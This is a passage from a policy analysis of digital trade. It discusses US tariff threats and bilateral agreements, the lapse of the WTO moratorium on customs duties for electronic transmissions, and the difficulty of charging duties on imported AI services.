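The commitments give the signatories limited protection. CCIA's *Mapping Digital Trade Provisions in Recent Agreements* (2026), a guide from an American technology industry group, covers ten signed agreements. Most state that they do not prevent either side from imposing new tariffs for reasons such as unfair trade or national security. The agreements take effect only after both sides complete their legal procedures.

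Refusing to sign a trade agreement can also mean higher tariffs. The Supreme Court struck down many of Trump's earlier tariffs in 2026, but the US trade representative proposed new ones on 14 economies in November under a different law. India would face up to 25%, or 17% with a trade agreement, and Vietnam 35% or 20%, according to Newsroom America's *USTR Proposes Section 301 Capacity Tariffs on 14 Economies* (2026). India sells about $87bn of goods a year to the United States. If the tariff covered half of them, the eight-point difference would add $3.5bn a year in duties. By comparison, a 10% tax on an Indian AI bill of 0.1% of GDP would raise about $0.4bn.

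### Customs duties on data

From 1998, WTO members repeatedly promised not to charge customs duties on "electronic transmissions". The promise lapsed after their ministerial conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026. Brazil and Türkiye wanted to extend it for two years, and the United States for almost five (Jose 2026, *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy*). Türkiye said in May that it would no longer block a temporary extension, but the WTO's General Council later met without reaching a decision (Law360, *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*).

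Many countries have replaced the promise with narrower ones. Sixty-seven members are bringing into effect among themselves an e-commerce agreement that permanently bans these duties, and 23 members announced a similar ban from 8 May. Both bans cover the content as well as the signal that carries it, so they would protect AI services from duties. The United States, Brazil, India and Pakistan have all questioned the legal standing of the larger arrangement, according to Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026). Several of the bilateral American agreements also include a permanent ban.

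Countries outside these arrangements may now charge duties on imported AI. Some developing countries want the right to do so because they rely on customs revenue and find it hard to tax foreign companies' profits. They also want to protect young domestic firms until those firms can compete. Critics say that the revenue would be small, that an ordinary consumption tax would collect it more efficiently, and that duties would raise costs for every business that uses digital services.

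A duty on AI would also be easy to avoid. It would apply only to imports, so a supplier could serve customers from a data centre inside the country and pay no duty. A government that wants data centres might welcome this, but it wouldn't get the revenue.

To charge a duty on imported AI, customs officers would first have to determine the value of each transmission, when it crosses the border and its country of origin. Jose lists all three among the unsolved problems. For example, an answer from a Chinese open-weight model running on an American company's servers in Singapore has no obvious origin. Indonesia is the only WTO member known to have created a customs category for software sent electronically. It set the duty at zero and has since promised the United States that it will abolish the category.
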